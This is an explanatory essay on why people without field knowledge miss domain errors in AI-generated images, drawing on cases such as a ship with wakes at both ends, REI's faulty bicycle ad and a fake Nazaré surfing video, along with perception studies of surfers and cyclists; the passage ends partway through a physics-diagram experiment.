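# Why non-experts miss domain errors in AI-generated images and text

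## What a domain error is

Image and text generators are AI systems that produce a picture, video or document from a written request. A *domain error* is a mistake in their output that a person can recognise only with knowledge of the field. Examples include a wave that breaks in a way real waves don't, and a properly formatted legal citation to a case that never existed. Most people who see such a picture or read such a document notice nothing wrong.

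Two pictures of cargo ships make a good small example. Philip Oh (2025), in *AI generated asset of ship with glaring error*, a post on Adobe's community forum, reported two generated stock images of bulk carriers, the large ships that haul ore, coal and grain. The pictures looked very real, but each ship had a long wake trailing behind it and another stretching out in front. Such ships travel only forwards, Oh explained, so the long wake belongs at the stern alone. (A bulk carrier can in fact run its engine astern to manoeuvre in port, but no ship goes both ways at once.)

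A forum volunteer replied that AI frequently makes errors of this type, that moderators don't catch them, and that the buyer has to judge whether a picture is fit for use. This is one person's impression. On 2 January 2026 an Adobe employee sent both pictures for internal review and added that their AI label might allow them to stay. A moderator could understandably miss the error in the ships, because the hull and the water each look convincing, and a viewer has to know something about ships to notice that the two don't fit together properly.

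### Three kinds of fault

Faults in generated content differ in how much a viewer must know to see them. An *artefact* is a fault of generation that anyone can see on looking closely, such as a sixth finger or garbled lettering. In an *error against everyday sense*, the drawing is clean but shows something that nearly every adult can recognise as wrong after a moment's thought, such as a landscape with two suns. To recognise a *domain error*, a viewer needs knowledge that most adults don't have.

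One picture can contain all three. In June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a road bike. Thubron's *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad* describes two artefacts in it, blurry lettering and handlebars at both the front and the rear. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, also listed a missing crank arm, the lever that carries a pedal. Anyone who has ridden a bicycle knows that it has two crank arms, so this error is a matter of everyday sense, although many people would need prompting to count them.

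Other faults in the same picture take a cyclist to notice. The cycling site Singletracks noted that the chain ran along the left side of the bike, while nearly every bicycle has it on the right. According to PPC Land, the disc brakes were on the wrong side of the wheel. PetaPixel's *Cycling Brand is Mocked Over AI Image of Handlebars* (2026) pointed out that the bike also had rim brakes, though a bicycle normally has only one of the two systems. One Reddit commenter listed at least ten structural errors. But a person who had never looked at a drivetrain could reject the advertisement because of the handlebars alone, without learning that the chain was wrong too.

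The advertisement stayed up for about a week, but this does not show that REI's own staff could not see the faults, because quite possibly nobody there who knew bicycles had looked at it. REI said that Meta, Instagram's owner, had automatically enrolled the company in an AI tool that altered a photograph supplied by the bicycle's maker. PPC Land reported that such changes can go live without the advertiser's explicit approval.

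The boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp. Many people who have watched the water from a ferry could work out what is wrong with Oh's ships if someone asked them about the wake, so that error is close to common sense. The wrong-side chain is a little further from it. Spotting a domain error may require knowing a single fact or having years of practice.

Researchers have mostly sorted flaws by what has gone wrong in the picture, which cuts across the question of who can see it. Vasir and Huh-Yoo (2025), in *Characterizing the Flaws of Image-Based AI-Generated Content*, analysed 482 Reddit posts about flaws that users of AI tools had run into. Gursimran Vasir, an undergraduate at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, had taught a Photoshop class at a children's summer camp, and, as Stevens News' *AI Blunders* (2025) recounts, the children could not find words for what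 was wrong with the pictures they got back. The study, which its authors presented as work in progress, proposes four categories:

- *Logical fallacy* covers results that go against standard understanding. The six-fingered hand and the landscape with two suns both belong here, so an artefact shares a heading with an error against everyday sense. Oh's ships would fit under it as well.
- *Misinformation* includes a picture of a requested city that looks nothing like the place. Whether that is a domain error depends on the city. Most people would miss the Eiffel Tower from a Paris skyline, and few could fault a street in Tashkent.
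- *Cultural bias* includes a picture of Christ on a surfboard, which a user received after asking for Christ walking on water in a stormy sea. Anyone who knows the story sees the mistake. It also includes the request for a "cleaning person" that kept producing women, where no single picture contains an error at all and the fault shows only across many.
- *AI surrealism* is the unease that a viewer feels when a picture is too smooth or its colours too perfect. A viewer can have that feeling about a picture in which every detail is correct.

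This sample is limited for studying domain errors because it includes only flaws that somebody noticed and posted about. The 482 posts cannot include an error that every user missed, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are.

A second taxonomy also groups obvious errors with ones that take specific knowledge to notice. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) uses five headings: anatomy, style, function, physics, and social and cultural norms. The last includes both bathing suits at a funeral, which anyone would question, and Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that are not commonly part of the uniform. A viewer in Kyiv might question the picture of the servicemen straight away, but most viewers elsewhere would have no reason to.

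### Authenticity and accuracy

An *authenticity judgement* is a decision about whether something was made by a machine or came from a person or a camera. An *accuracy judgement* is a decision about whether its content is correct, whoever made it. People regularly confuse the two because they often discover that a picture is generated by noticing a glaring mistake. But answering one question doesn't settle the other. For example, Adobe's AI label shows buyers where the ship pictures came from, but the pictures are still inaccurate because the ships have a wake at each end.

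| | What it shows or says is correct | What it shows or says is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine made it** | A generated bulk carrier with its long wake at the stern only | Oh's bulk carriers, with a wake ahead and a wake astern |
| **It came from a camera** | The photograph of Gabriel Medina above a wave at the 2024 Olympics | Footage of a tidal bore on an Indonesian river, with a caption that calls it a tsunami |

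Accuracy here covers the caption as well as the image. The tidal-bore clip shows a woman filming herself as a surge of water sweeps her along, and one account's post of it, captioned as a selfie with a tsunami, drew more than 41 million views, according to Snopes' *Video Shows Woman Taking Selfie During a Tsunami?*. The footage was genuine, but it showed the Bono, a wave that runs up the Kampar River when the tide comes in and is not caused by an earthquake. Surfers travel to ride it, so a well-travelled surfer was more likely than most people to spot the mistake. The same confusion recurred in October 2026, when Vaidyanathan, in *Huntington Beach hit by tsunami waves*, traced a supposed Californian tsunami to high tides and the swell from a tropical storm. A tool that detects generated video could have worked perfectly without catching either mistake.

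A generated video that supposedly shows the Chilean surfer Dominique Charrier riding a giant wave at Nazaré, Portugal, fooled several news outlets. A Chilean content creator quoted in Antena 3's *La falsa hazaña de una surfista chilena* said it did not fool the eye of a surfer.

The REI bicycle doesn't fit well in either row because the image began as a photograph from a real shoot with a hired model, and software then altered it. We can give a clear answer to whether REI sells a bicycle like this, but not to whether the image is real.

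Much of the research on how well people check generated content measures authenticity judgements, because these are easier to score than accuracy judgements. An experimenter always knows which pictures came out of the generator. Before accuracy judgements can be scored, someone who knows the field must go through every item and work out what is wrong with it. Results on authenticity are therefore plentiful, but they don't show how well people spot errors. A person may be very good at sensing that a machine made a picture and not know that the chain is on the wrong side.

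### Hits, misses and false alarms

Either kind of judgement can go wrong in two ways. A reviewer can let a faulty item pass, which is a *miss*, or flag a sound one, which is a *false alarm*. Flagging a faulty item is a *hit*. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items flagged.

Kamali and colleagues tested judgments of authenticity in an online experiment. In its main phase, in 2024, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers on whether pictures were real or generated. They were right about generated pictures 76% of the time and about real photographs 74% of the time. If "faulty" means "generated", that is a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, so about one in four answers about real photographs wrongly called them generated. The researchers had picked the most realistic pictures they could make and left out any that more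 than 90% of answers got right, so these rates don't apply to the general mix of pictures in a social media feed.

The hit rate and false alarm rate must be considered together, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless. Participants in this experiment initially called 63% of pictures fake, though this bias weakened after a few images. Such a bias raises both hits and false alarms without any gain in skill. Researchers therefore combine the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, which is how well a reviewer separates faulty from sound items, regardless of how readily they flag items in general.

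Some genuine surfing images have been suspected of being fake. The Medina photograph shows the Brazilian upright in the air beside his board with one finger raised, and CBS News' *As stunning Olympic surfing photo goes viral* (2024) reported that many people wondered whether it was the work of AI or Photoshop. Jerome Brouillet of Agence France-Presse had taken it in Tahiti, anticipating the gesture because Medina often made it after a good ride. World Press Photo's *Gabriel Medina During the Paris 2024 Olympic Games* (2025) explains that Medina was "kicking out", throwing his weight onto the back of the board to force it into the air at the end of a ride. Someone who doesn't know the move can mistake a lucky moment for an impossible one. *A Giant Tuna Leaps Through the Waves* (Jang, 2026) describes viewers raising the same suspicion in September 2026 about a genuine video of a bluefin tuna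 leaping from the sea during a surfing lesson in Cornwall. Neither report of these suspicions identifies the doubters, so some may have been surfers. But knowledge of a field should help people both catch what is wrong and accept what is merely surprising.

### Who counts as an expert

An *expert reviewer* checks content and has training or long practice in the specific field it is about. A *lay reviewer* checks content without either. The same person can be an expert reviewer on one subject and a lay reviewer on another. For example, a bicycle mechanic who would immediately reject the REI picture may see nothing odd about a ship with two wakes.

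Practice at checking pictures doesn't make someone an expert in what the pictures show. A moderator at a stock library may look at hundreds of images a day and become very quick at spotting extra fingers and warped text, but is still a lay reviewer of bulk carriers. A news editor checking a picture of a big wave is a lay reviewer too. Seniority, general education and familiarity with AI tools don't replace the specific fact about wakes that a reviewer needs to spot the error.

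### Why the problem grows as artefacts disappear

A lay reviewer who cannot see a domain error may still reject the picture that contains it because of an artefact elsewhere in the frame. This protection is accidental, and it weakens as generators improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large batch of pictures contains 100 with a domain error, and 60 of those also have a visible artefact. A lay reviewer who rejects every picture with an artefact stops 60 of the 100 and lets 40 through. A better generator then produces a batch of the same size in which only 50 pictures have a domain error, and five of those have an artefact. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, stops five and lets 45 through, so more pictures with domain errors reach the public even though the generator produces half as many.

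There is decent evidence that the obvious signs of AI generation are disappearing from images. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, examined 100 generated faces from each of five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Teeth of the wrong number or shape appeared in up to a fifth of the faces from the oldest generator, in between a fifth and a half of those from the next two, and in none from the two newest, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) also describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 as having fewer visible artefacts than earlier models. *ArtifactLens* (2026) describes generators as so realistic that artefacts are often the only remaining sign that an image is generated. A picture without artefacts therefore gives a lay reviewer very few clues.

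Guo and colleagues also found overly smooth skin in more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces, though it was absent from those made by the three older generators. Their 524 participants did not necessarily find pictures from newer models harder to identify as generated. Visible traces therefore don't disappear steadily with newer models, because new ones appear. But these findings concern authenticity. Waxy skin helps a viewer guess that a machine made the picture, not judge whether the bicycle next to the face could be ridden. If a publisher or stock library accepts generated images, that guess isn't a reason to reject the picture.

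Domain errors have not gone away in the meantime. *Knowledge Visualization* (2026) tested image generators on pictures that must follow the rules of a field as well as look plausible, using tasks drawn from teaching curricula and a checklist of specific requirements for each task. Even leading models struggled with precise symbols and logical reasoning, among other things. That was in April 2026, and newer models may well do better. Comparing these results with the counts of bad teeth would not show how fast the gap is growing, because they come from different models and different kinds of picture.

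## What surfers see in a generated surfing picture

Most people see a wave, a board and a person standing up in a surfing picture. A surfer also notices which way the wave is breaking, where the rider is on it and which foot is in front. These details have to fit together, but a generator can draw each one convincingly and still combine them in a way that would not occur in real surfing.

### The parts of a wave

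A wave breaks when it runs into shallow water. The seabed slows it down, the front gets steeper, and the top topples forward. A wave that is good for surfing starts breaking at the *peak*, its highest part, and the break spreads sideways, leaving white foam behind it. Surfers say that such a wave *peels*. A wave that breaks along its whole length at once is a *closeout*, which leaves a rider no unbroken section to ride.

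The *face* is the unbroken front slope of a wave. The *lip* is the top edge, which pitches forward as the wave breaks. The *pocket* is the steep part of the face right beside the breaking section, where the wave pushes hardest. The *shoulder* is the gentler slope further along, and the *trough* is the low water at the foot of the face.

A surfer normally rides across the face, away from the foam and towards the shoulder. So a picture of someone travelling along a wave should usually show white water behind the rider and open face ahead. Surfers name a wave's direction from the view of a rider facing the shore. A *right* peels to the rider's right, so someone watching from the beach sees it run to the left. Some peaks break both ways, and two surfers can share one by heading in opposite directions.

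Some genuine photographs break this rule. A rider who has got too far out on the shoulder may do a *cutback*, a turn back towards the foam. A single frame of a cutback shows the surfer pointing the "wrong" way, so someone who has only just learned the rule could easily mistake the picture for a fake.

### The rider and the board

Surfers stand sideways on the board. A *regular* surfer has the left foot forward and a *goofy* surfer has the right foot forward. Both stances are correct, and most people keep the same one for life. Stance and direction together determine which way the body faces. A regular surfer faces the wave when going right and has their back to it when going left.

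The *leash* is a cord that stops the board from getting away after a fall. One end attaches to the deck near the tail and the other goes around the rear ankle (the right ankle for a regular-footed surfer), so the cord trails behind the surfer. The fins sit under the tail, where they grip the water and keep the back of the board from sliding sideways.

On most waves, the surfer lies on the board and paddles until the wave picks it up. LM Neuquén's *El impactante video de una joven surfista que desafió una ola* explains that giant waves are hard to paddle into because of their size and speed, so a jet ski pulls the surfer up to speed on a rope. Surfers call this *tow-in*. Tow surfers often put their feet in straps on the deck and wear no leash, so a missing ankle leash is not a reason to suspect a picture of a huge wave.

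| Feature | What must be true | Why a non-surfer would not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Foam and open face | A rider travelling along the wave has foam behind and unbroken face ahead, unless turning back towards the foam | Any wave with some white water on it looks like a breaking wave |
| Lip | It pitches from the steep part of the wave, next to the foam, and doesn't curl over a flat shoulder | A curl anywhere makes the wave look more like a wave |
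| Position | The rider is on a part of the wave steep enough to keep the board moving, often in or near the pocket | A person standing upright seems to be surfing successfully |
| Stance | The front foot, the direction of travel and the side of the body facing the wave all agree | Either foot looks natural in front |
| Leash | If there is one, it runs from the tail to the rear leg | The cord is thin, and one ankle seems as good as the other |
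| Fins | They are under the tail | They are under water in most surfing pictures |
| Start of the ride | The surfer paddles in, or, on most giant waves, lets go of a tow rope | Clips often start when the surfer is already riding |

Some of these checks only require knowing one fact and looking at the picture again. For example, anyone who has read the row on fins can apply it. The row on the lip is harder to apply because the viewer has to judge whether a particular piece of water is steep enough to break, which people mostly learn by watching a lot of waves.

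A picture can also pass all the checks and still be wrong. If someone flips a photograph from left to right, a regular-footed surfer on a right-hand wave becomes a goofy-footed surfer on a left-hand wave, with the leash still on the rear ankle. To catch the change, a viewer would have to know the surfer or the beach, or spot reversed lettering on the board. A viewer who knows surfing can judge whether a ride is possible, but often can't tell whether this person rode this wave.

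### The video credited to Dominique Charrier

Dominique Charrier, the Chilean surfer whose name was on the generated Nazaré video, is a 23-year-old from Pichilemu. She rode a real giant wave on 20 November 2026 at Praia do Norte, the beach at Nazaré where an undersea canyon concentrates the Atlantic swell. LM Neuquén and Minutouno's *Tiene 23 años e impresionó surfeando una ola* both give that date, and El Comercio put the wave's height at about 20 metres.

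In the post quoted by Infobae's *El video de la impactante actuación de una atleta que surfeó* (2026), Charrier said the wind was poor and giant bumps in the water made it hard to stay on the rope while looking for a wave. She had fallen a couple of times and was very frightened. Most of the other surfers were leaving when the French surfer Eric Rebière offered her one more chance. She took it, and was pleased to have held a line that kept the breaking wave from catching her. Her mention of the rope fits a tow-in, and Chilevisión's *¡Histórica! Dominique Charrier se convirtió en la primera surfista chilena* also describes her surfing at Nazaré that way.

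BioBioChile's *Chilena Dominique Charrier se viraliza al surfear una gigante ola en Nazaré* (2026) reported on 23 November that her own video of the ride had gone viral. AI-generated clips followed, according to TVN's *Surfista chilena* (2026), and people shared one of them under her name. The Greek news site Newsbomb reported in *Δάμασε ένα τεράστιο κύμα, αλλά το βίντεο… ήταν ψεύτικο* that that clip got millions of views.

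Charrier complained that "international pages", some for sport and others for news, had repeated the clip. Newsbomb cites Fox News for the claim that even large sports and news pages ran it without checking, but neither Newsbomb nor Antena 3 names any of them. We also don't know whether anyone at those outlets examined the video before posting it, so the case can't show how often an editor who looks carefully misses such errors.

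The footage was false, but the caption would have passed a quick check because it was largely true. Charrier is a real surfer who had ridden a giant wave at Nazaré a few days earlier, and an editor who searched for her name would have found several genuine reports of the ride.

### Which of her objections took a surfer to see

Charrier raised three objections to the video in a response that TVN published on 30 November. She also wrote that she understood why people who don't surf might be unable to tell whether the video was AI-generated. But some of her objections require much more knowledge of surfing than others.

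The first was that the face was not hers: "esa ni siquiera es mi cara". She and her family could see this immediately from personal knowledge. A stranger who knew nothing about waves could have checked it by comparing the clip with a photograph of her, provided the face was large enough to make out.

She then wrote "yo surfeo para el otro lado" ("I surf the other way"). This too is mainly personal knowledge. Surfers ride in both directions, so a surfer who had never seen Charrier's ride would find nothing odd about a woman heading the other way along a wave. Surfing experience adds the habit of noticing direction. A non-surfer could have spotted the difference by comparing the clip with Charrier's own video, but would rarely think to compare direction.

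Only her last objection, "las olas no se agarran así" ("waves aren't caught like that"), is about surfing in general. If she was right, the video contained a domain error regardless of who was on the board. She didn't explain in the post what was wrong. She could have meant the way the surfer gets onto the wave, which at Nazaré usually involves a jet ski, or a finer point of position or timing.

Some surfers, including Charrier herself, do paddle into big waves, so a non-surfer would be wrong to treat that remark as a rule that nobody does. According to LM Neuquén, she won a Big Wave Challenge award in September 2025 for the biggest wave that a woman had caught by paddling. A reviewer who rejected every large wave without a jet ski would reject genuine footage, including rides where the jet ski had left the frame before the clip began.

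A lay reviewer with a reference video and a reason to use it could therefore have spotted two of the three faults. Charrier complained partly about this, calling it disrespectful that the people running the pages had not investigated a little more before publishing.

Chile's fact-checking site Fast Check seems to have used much the same method. Newsbomb reports that the site found differences between the clip and authentic footage of Charrier, that AI-detection tools found further signs of digital creation, and that Fast Check concluded the footage was not real. Newsbomb doesn't list the differences. Comparing the clip with authentic footage can show that it is not of Charrier, and detection tools can help judge whether it is real. Neither method requires anyone to judge whether a wave can be caught in the way shown.

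The case is also weaker evidence that surfers can spot fakes than it first appears. Charrier knew she had not ridden that wave, so she never had to judge the clip from its appearance alone. David Ávila, the content creator Antena 3 quoted on what surfers notice, already regarded the clip as a hoax when he commented on it. Other surfers may have believed the clip and scrolled past, and they would have had little reason to say so later.

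### Fins on the deck

Earlier generators made surfing errors that were much easier to name. Around 2023, a writer for the surf magazine The Inertia tried to design surfboards with Midjourney, an image generator. The first, a high-performance shortboard, came out fairly normal. In later ones, Midjourney often put the fins on top of the board, even on a *gun*, the long, narrow board that surfers use on big waves.

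The writer wished the owner good luck in fitting a traction pad, the grippy foam that many surfers stick to the deck near the tail, under the rear foot. The error is obvious to surfers because the fins would be where that foot has to go, and in the air instead of the water. Someone who has never carried a surfboard has probably seen boards mostly from above, with the fins hidden. A fin on top might even look right to them, because a shark has one there.

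This was an informal test by one person, who also asked for boards made of porcelain and of a quilt. It can't be used to estimate an error rate or to judge current generators. But it is a clear example of a domain error that depends on a single fact. The picture stops being convincing once a non-surfer knows that the fins go underneath the board.

### The wave that won a photography competition

In a less obvious case from early February 2023, the Australian camera and electronics retailer DigiDirect gave the top prize in its summer photo contest to what looked like a drone shot of two surfers heading out to sea at sunrise. PetaPixel's *This AI Image Fooled Judges and Won a Photography Contest* (2023) reports that the Sydney studio Absolutely Ai then announced it had generated the picture. Pacific Longboarder's *Man or machine Is this Australias most controversial photo* (2023), which reprints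 a news.com.au report, says the prize was a $100 voucher and the studio turned it down.

TechRadar's *An AI-generated image has won a photo contest* describes the judges of the small contest as photography professionals. The studio had made the winning image with Midjourney, using simple prompts such as "two surfers" and "wave crashing". In the 24 hours after DigiDirect posted the winner on Instagram, nobody seemed to suspect it.

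Jamie Sissons, the studio's founder, told TechRadar he thought the picture was over-saturated, which is a photographer's complaint about colour. He also said that the wave "doesn't quite crash the right way" and that the run-off and the lines through the waves were slightly off. If he was right, the picture contained domain errors, and the judges were lay reviewers on the movement of water.

They also misjudged whether the picture was authentic, though one might expect photographers to do better at that. However, they were choosing an attractive summer photograph, and nothing suggests that anyone had asked them to look for generated entries. Judges can miss a fault they are able to recognise if they aren't checking for it.

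Australian Photography's *AI generated image wins Australian photo comp* reports that some Instagram commenters said the image was clearly fake and someone should have recognised it. They commented after the studio had revealed that the image was AI-generated, so their comments aren't evidence that they could spot the fake unaided. A fair test would have collected their opinions of the image and some real drone shots before the announcement.

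People who know surfing don't always notice the error either. The Inertia's *AI-Generated Surf Image Wins Australian Photo Competition* called the image "perfect" and named no fault in the wave. It even describes a surfer riding a wave at sunset, while PetaPixel describes two surfers paddling out at sunrise. Its writer was arguing about what surf photography is for and had no particular reason to inspect the water.

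In response, DigiDirect planned to check authenticity by asking future winners for the raw camera file, which records details of the camera used. Confirming that a photograph is genuine and unaltered would also rule out physical errors, because a camera can't photograph a wave that breaks in an impossible way. Judges would then not need to assess the wave, but they would still need to check the caption.

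### Real surf that people called fake

Like the photograph of Gabriel Medina, Randy Dible's surfing pictures were genuine but drew suspicion. In 2026 Dible, a San Diego photographer, posted pictures of surf breaking in front of the city's skyline and the Coronado Bridge. PetaPixel's *Photographer Has Two Sets of Photos Falsely Accused of Being Fake* reports that Instagram users called them fake. One user, certain that Dible had combined separate photographs, bet him $1,000 that he couldn't prove otherwise. Dible replied that he didn't own Photoshop. He thought the doubters didn't understand that he was using a very long telephoto lens.

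How tall something looks depends roughly on its height divided by its distance. Suppose a photographer stands 50 metres from a two-metre wave, and a 100-metre tower stands behind the wave, 5 kilometres from the photographer. The wave looks twice as tall as the tower. If the photographer moves back until the wave is 500 metres away, the tower is 5,450 metres away and looks more than four times as tall as the wave. A long lens enlarges both equally, so the city looks much taller than the surf in the finished picture.

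People doubted the skyline in Dible's picture, so a surfer could not have settled the argument by confirming that the wave was breaking properly. The relevant expertise was in photography. Knowing the place may even have misled the accusers who were locals, because people who have often stood on the beach know how small the city looks from there to the naked eye.

Dible eventually took a television reporter to the spot where he had taken the pictures. On the same day as the surf dispute, the local CBS station had rejected his photographs of two wild flamingos because his camera's clock was wrong and the files were dated 2000. A rule requiring original files with plausible dates would therefore have counted against him even though his pictures were real.

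Some viewers also wondered whether a real clip of a surfer at Nazaré, on a wave of more than 10 metres, was AI, according to El Heraldo de México's *Surfista se vuelve viral por dominar impactante ola*. Most people rarely see very large waves, so size alone can make a clip seem suspicious. But size is a poor clue at Nazaré, where waves can exceed 30 metres.

### What experiments with surfers have measured

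Two studies come close to measuring how much surfing experience improves a person's judgement of a wave, which anecdotes like these can't show. In *Eddie would(n't) go!*, Furley and Dörr (2016) showed videos of approaching waves to 76 people, ranging from highly experienced surfers to a control group who didn't surf. The participants pressed a button for each wave they would try to catch. The quality of their decisions rose linearly with their surfing experience, and the more experienced surfers were especially good at deciding which waves *not* to surf.

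That last result gives some reason to think surfers could check pictures well, since checking also consists largely of knowing what to reject. But the tasks differ, because a wave that nobody should try to surf can still be real, and a generator can put a rider doing something impossible on a wave that looks surfable. Furley and Dörr also compared people who already differed in experience, so their results can't establish that surfing produced the skill. People with a good eye for waves may be more likely to keep surfing.

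The second study, *Eye-gaze behaviour of expert and novice surfers in a simulated surf environment* (Luke, Neumann and colleagues, 2022), compared where 12 expert and 12 novice surfers looked. According to Surf Simply's *Seaing Waves*, which includes an interview with lead author Ian Luke, the novices had surfed fewer than 20 times and the experts had surfed professionally for at least two years. The participants wore a headset that tracked their eyes while they watched 360-degree footage that the professional surfer Bede Durbidge had filmed while riding high and low waves.

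The experts spotted approaching waves sooner than the novices did and spent more time looking at the pocket, shoulder and lip. The novices looked mainly at the trough and other less useful areas. Luke, who calls himself a very novice surfer, told Surf Simply that some experts spotted waves so far off that he couldn't yet see anything rideable in them.

This suggests that non-surfers might miss a badly drawn lip because they hardly look at it, but the study doesn't test that explanation. It had only 24 participants, who stood on solid ground in a laboratory, and how long someone looks at part of a wave doesn't show whether they would notice a mistake there.

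An incident during pilot testing is closer to the task of checking a picture. One expert was stepping frame by frame through footage from inside a *barrel*, the hollow space under a pitching lip. He pointed to part of the wall of water and said the wave was about to collapse. A few frames later it did, and drove the surfer into a sandbank. He had predicted the collapse from what was nearly a still image. Luke told this as a striking story and gave no count of how often experts made such predictions and were wrong.

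The two studies show that experienced surfers look at waves differently and judge them better, but neither used generated images, so they don't measure how many errors surfers would catch in a generated video, or how many more than other people. To measure that, researchers would need to show both groups correct and faulty surfing pictures and ask what was wrong with each one they rejected. The correct pictures should include some cutbacks and some very large waves, because non-surfers could easily mistake those for errors.

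## Why the untrained eye passes over the error

A non-surfer who accepts a badly drawn wave has probably never considered whether it is drawn correctly. The viewer takes in the general scene, matches it to a rough memory of similar scenes, notices no contradiction and so doesn't look more closely. An expert has an advantage at each of these steps. Psychologists have mostly studied the steps separately, and seldom with generated pictures, so the account below combines findings from quite different experiments.

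### Taking in the general scene

Arryn Robbins, a psychologist who studies how people search for things by eye, noticed AI-generated pictures of tiny homes filling her social media feed. *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people* (Robbins, 2025) describes obvious errors in many of them, such as a staircase to nowhere or a sink inside another sink. Commenters rarely mentioned these errors and admired how the homes looked.

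Robbins compares visual attention to a zoom lens. People scrolling through a feed keep the lens wide and take in the gist, because picking out fine detail takes effort. They also miss things they aren't looking for, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, viewers counting the passes in a basketball game missed a person in a gorilla suit crossing the scene.

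This explains the houses well, because their faults go against everyday sense. Anyone can see that a staircase leads nowhere once somebody points to it. Pointing helps less with a domain error, because a non-surfer can look straight at the lip of a badly drawn wave and see nothing wrong with it.

Experts may get more from the first look. Brams and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of expert vision in fields including radiology, aviation and football, and concluded that the most important skill experts develop is directing attention to the information that matters for the task. In medicine, experts stood out more for their extended visual span, which lets them take in more of the image at once. The results varied too much for any single theory to fit every field, so a surfer's eye may not work like a radiologist's. But the surfers who watched the lip and pocket while novices watched the trough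 fit the general pattern.

### Matching it to a coarse memory

Most people have seen thousands of bicycles, so the bicycle is a good test of how much people learn from seeing something often. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. Lawson then asked them to pick the correct version of each part from four pictures, since someone might know where a chain goes but draw it badly.

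Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle. A frame that joins the two wheels makes steering impossible, and pedals outside the chain can't drive the chain. In the correct version, the chain ran around the pedals and the back wheel. WWNO (2015), a public radio station, described the three wrong versions, in which the chain ran around the pedals and the front wheel, the pedals and both wheels, or the pedals alone.

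The table gives the percentage of people who made each error, first in the drawing and then in the choice among four pictures.

| Group | Frame | Pedals | Chain | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 12 / 26 | 7 / 4 | 36 / 28 | 44 / 40 |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 23 / 46 | 11 / 5 | 50 / 43 | 60 / 55 |
| 68 cycling experts | 3 / 7 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 9 | 9 / 13 |
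| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 2 / 7 | 3 / 0 | 12 / 5 | 16 / 12 |

The frame looks easier to draw than to recognise only because of the scoring. In her account for general readers, also called *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson explains that many people were so unsure of the frame that they left it out, and she didn't count an omission as an error.

Among participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride a bicycle and 45% owned one. They did better than chance, since a person choosing at random among four pictures would be wrong 75% of the time. Still, more than a quarter of the first group chose the wrong chain even though the right one was printed on the same page.

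Lawson told the second group that she didn't care about wobbly lines and wanted them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers. Despite this hint, they made more errors than the first group, which Lawson attributed largely to the higher proportion of women among them. Male non-experts made about a third as many errors as female ones, and differences in cycling experience didn't fully account for the gap. In similar tests with rowing boats and cranes, Lawson found no clear difference between the sexes.

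The experts came mostly from a cycling campaign and from clubs, and 88% of them cycled at least weekly. Their low error rates rule out that the task was simply confusing. But we can't tell from the study whether they learned where the parts go by riding bicycles or by repairing them, because most of the people who did a lot of one also did the other. Frequent riding doesn't guarantee this knowledge, since one woman who said she cycled most days drew both the frame and the chain wrongly.

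An expert remembers how an object's parts depend on one another. On a bicycle, turning the pedals pulls the chain, the chain turns the back wheel, and the front wheel has to stay free to steer. Someone who remembers only that a bicycle has two wheels, pedals and a chain will find all of them in a picture where the chain runs around both wheels.

### Meeting no contradiction

When Lawson's non-experts could look at a real bicycle, they did about as well as the cycling experts. She connected this with Kevin O'Regan's suggestion that people use the world as an "outside memory". People have little reason to memorise where a chain goes if they can check by looking at a bicycle.

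That arrangement works as long as the bicycle is real. If a generated picture shows the chain in the wrong place, a person who relies on the picture to find out where the chain goes fills the gap in their memory with the mistake, and the picture then looks correct to them. This is an inference from Lawson's results, since nobody in her experiments had a faulty bicycle to copy. But it would explain why a domain error can be in plain view without seeming odd.

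Some of the people who had a real bicycle in front of them thought they had already known what they learned by looking at it. One commented, "I realised I knew more about bicycles than I thought". A lay reviewer could likewise pick up a false detail from a generated picture and believe they had known it all along.

The chain on the left in REI's advertisement is harder to catch than any error Lawson tested. Her wrong versions would have spoiled the bicycle's steering or drive, so a participant could in principle have worked out the answer. But knowing what a chain does doesn't help a non-cyclist work out which side it belongs on. Lawson noted that people also remember coins and road signs surprisingly badly, and the direction a coin's head faces is the same sort of detail. Cyclists know the chain's side from handling bicycles, just as surfers know which ankle the leash goes on.

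People can also miss an error when they have the knowledge to spot it. The Psychonomic Society's *When your own mother might be an invisible gorilla* discusses six experiments by Wood and Simons on memory and change detection. It concludes that people don't always use information they have, and that the effort needed to access it affects whether they do. That might be why someone who knows that bicycles have two crank arms doesn't count them in an advertisement. Long practice may reduce that effort for experts, although the experiments didn't compare experts with novices.

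### Never starting the closer check

Psychologists use the *flicker task* to find out what people look at first. Two versions of a picture alternate on a screen with a blank between them. Viewers have to find the difference, and they struggle even though they know something is changing. Simons and Ambinder (2005) explain that the blank makes the brightness change everywhere at once, which hides the local change that would otherwise show where the difference is.

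Werner and Thies (2000) tried this with photographs of American football. Their experts were players, coaches and referees from a league in Germany, and their novices were students at the University of Göttingen with little or no experience of the game. According to Morphew, Mestre and colleagues in *Attention differences in viewing physics diagrams among experts and novices*, the experts were faster at finding changes that mattered to the game's strategy, such as a ball appearing on the ground, than changes that didn't, such as a change in a player's shadow. They were also faster with the meaningful football changes than with changes in traffic scenes.

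Morphew and colleagues then ran a version with physics diagrams. Each diagram appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a black screen for a tenth of a second. In 15 pairs of diagrams the change affected the physics, and in another 15 it did not. The participants were 19 graduate students who taught mechanics, 20 students taking the mechanics course, and 20 education students with no recent college physics.

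The graduate students found the relevant changes 479 milliseconds faster than the irrelevant ones. The mechanics students were 258 milliseconds faster on relevant changes and the education students were 342 milliseconds slower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

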